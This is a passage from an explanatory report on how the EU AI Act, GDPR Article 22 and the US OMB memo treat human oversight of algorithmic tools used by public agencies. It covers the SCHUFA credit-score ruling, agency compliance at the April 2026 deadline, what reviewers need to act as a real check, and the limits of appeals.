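A tool that flags benefit claims for a fraud check is high-risk, even though a case handler then takes over, because the flag itself can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a specific benefits claim is also high-risk. But software that only suggests which official should assess a claim is not, according to the European Commission.

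On this reading, the Act's oversight duties would not apply to rankings like Boston's and the EPA's if an EU agency used them, and probably not to Senegal's audit score. They would apply to the Dutch childcare model. An assistant that summarises asylum interviews, like the British one, would come under the migration entry, though its provider could try to show that it does only preparatory work. The list has no entry for choosing which families a child-protection agency investigates. According to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page, the list also does not cover police tools that predict where burglaries will happen without identifying anyone.

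These boundaries make sense if the main worry is harm to the person the tool assesses. An unnecessary inspection takes up a restaurant's morning, whereas a family that loses its benefits may lose its home. But a ranking can also harm people it does not assess, such as the customers of a dirty restaurant at the bottom of the inspection list.

### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already applies to tools that assess people. Its Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Under the AI Act's draft guidelines, a provider can't take a tool out of the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement. An agency might similarly hope to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every output.

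In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the inputs and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

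The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract, according to the law firm Michalsons. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the ruling rested on the factual finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The ruling concerned two private companies, so it is uncertain how far it applies within a public agency. By the same reasoning, though, Article 22 might still apply to an agency when an official approves nearly everything a benefits score suggests. A high rate of agreement would not settle whether it applies, but the agency could measure how much the score influences officials' decisions with a trial like Dane County's.

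Under an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, national law may authorise fully automated decisions if it also provides suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example, and adds that people should still be able to obtain human intervention and an explanation, and to challenge the decision. It is unclear whether choosing someone for a tax audit affects them significantly enough for the article to apply.

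A proposed reform would have weakened Article 22, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states dropped the change in a compromise draft. The wider reform had not passed as of 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### The American rules for high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets AI rules for US federal agencies, including independent regulators, in a memo titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memo classes AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, civil rights, access to government services, or human health and safety. As in the EU, a tool stays in this class even if a human reviews its output.

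This definition can cover inspection rankings that the EU leaves out, because it includes effects on companies and on public safety. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless an official explains in writing why they are not. These uses include safety-critical food safety mechanisms, fraud detection in government services, and risk assessments for immigration detention.

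But the memo does not count software as AI if it only follows rules that people defined. The memo may therefore not cover ICE's detention tool, because officials chose and weighted its risk factors. Officers can still defer to a points table as easily as to a random forest.

Before using a high-impact tool, an agency must test it and assess its expected benefits and harms. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the tool, train and assess the staff who operate it, and provide "suitable" human oversight. People affected by a decision made with the tool must be able to get a timely human review and, when appropriate, to appeal. These duties partly meet Green's proposal that agencies justify a tool before adopting it, but an agency does not have to show that its human oversight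 works.

Small pilot programs are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct critical operations. The memo creates no rights for the public, so someone a tool wrongly flags probably can't rely on the memo in court.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The EPA's one deployed high-impact use, apparently its hazardous-waste model, did not yet meet all the requirements. That model has some of the best field evidence of any tool in regulation, so failing to meet every requirement does not necessarily mean a tool is bad.

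The Labor Department, which includes OSHA, listed one high-impact use, a program that removes personal information, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed none. The departments that run ICE and the FDA had not posted updated inventories.

Several agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI uses. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, and the EPA reclassified a records system. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the new compliance entries for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. Some of these changes may have been sensible corrections, since a records system does not necessarily determine anyone's rights.

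Others are harder to defend. The Small Business Administration piloted a tool to detect fraud in pandemic loans, and its managers told the agency's inspector general that the tool was not high-impact. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the inspector general disagreed. The phrase "a principal basis" leaves room for such disputes, because an agency can always describe a fraud flag as just one of the things its staff consider.

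### What a reviewer needs to be a real check

All these rules rest on the assumption that a person who understands a tool and is free to reject its advice will reject it when it is wrong. Green doubts this, and the override records and experiments described earlier support the assumption only in some settings. To reject wrong advice, a reviewer would need at least information, time, authority and an assurance that disagreeing will not be held against her.

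| What the reviewer needs | EU AI Act | GDPR, Article 22 | US memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | About the tool, but not expressly about the case | For the person affected, not the reviewer | Training on the tool |
| Time | Only "necessary support" | Not mentioned | No limit on workload |
| Authority to override | Yes | Implied by the right to human intervention | Only "suitable" oversight |
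| No penalty for disagreeing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The AI Act would have entitled the Dutch reviewers to a score they could interpret. But a reviewer who knows how a tool works in general can still fail to notice that it has entered zeros for one family's history. Allegheny's screeners made up for such errors because they had access to the family's records, which none of these rules expressly guarantees.

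The law is weakest on how much time reviewers get. Article 26 leaves agencies free to organise their own resources, so an agency could train its reviewers well and still give each of them 160 flagged claims in an eight-hour day, which allows three minutes per claim.

The Act requires that whoever is assigned oversight be able to override any output, but the agency decides who that is. It could name a few supervisors and make the officers who know the cases ask for permission to override, as Dutch food inspectors had to with INSPECT.

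An agency that wants to protect reviewers who disagree with the tool has to write its own rules to do so. A simple first step would be to ask reviewers for their reasons in a sample of all decisions, not only when they override the tool.

An agency could test the legal assumption by planting errors, as in the café experiment proposed earlier, and counting how many its reviewers catch. The American memo requires agencies to assess staff who operate a tool. That assessment could include such a test, but the memo does not require one.

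### Responsibility and appeal

Oversight duties can be worth having even if reviewers do not make decisions more accurate, because they determine who has to answer for a decision. In the SCHUFA case, one company had the explanation for the woman's score and another had the power to lend to her, but neither accepted responsibility for the score. A rule that makes a particular official answerable prevents this.

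Green's objection still applies, because that official may have had little chance of spotting the error. The American signature requirement partly addresses it, because the person who accepts the tool's risk is on record before any reviewer sees a case. The AI Act likewise places its duties on the provider and the agency. Neither rule stops a manager from informally blaming the reviewer.

Oversight duties also give people someone to appeal to, and an appeal is a much better opportunity to find mistakes than routine review. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 benefit claims and 100 of the flags are wrong. A reviewer who reads all the files will find one wrong flag in every ten. Now suppose that half of the wrongly flagged families appeal, and 5 percent of the others do. The appeals officer receives 50 + 45 = 95 files, and more than half of them contain a wrong flag:

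50 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.53.

She also hears from the family, so she may learn facts that neither the tool nor the first reviewer had. The other 50 wrongly flagged families get no help from her, and they may be the least able to write a letter or pay a lawyer.

An appeal can correct a decision only if the person hearing it is allowed to reach a different result. Dutch parents could write to officials and go to court, but for years both officials and courts applied the same harsh rule. A successful appeal may also leave the tool in use. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that Dutch administrative courts review individual decisions, while anyone challenging an agency's use of an algorithm as such has to go to the civil courts.

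Appeals have a further limit for inspectorates. A restaurant owner can complain about an unwarranted inspection, but when the tool wrongly ranks a restaurant as safe, its customers don't know there is anything to appeal.
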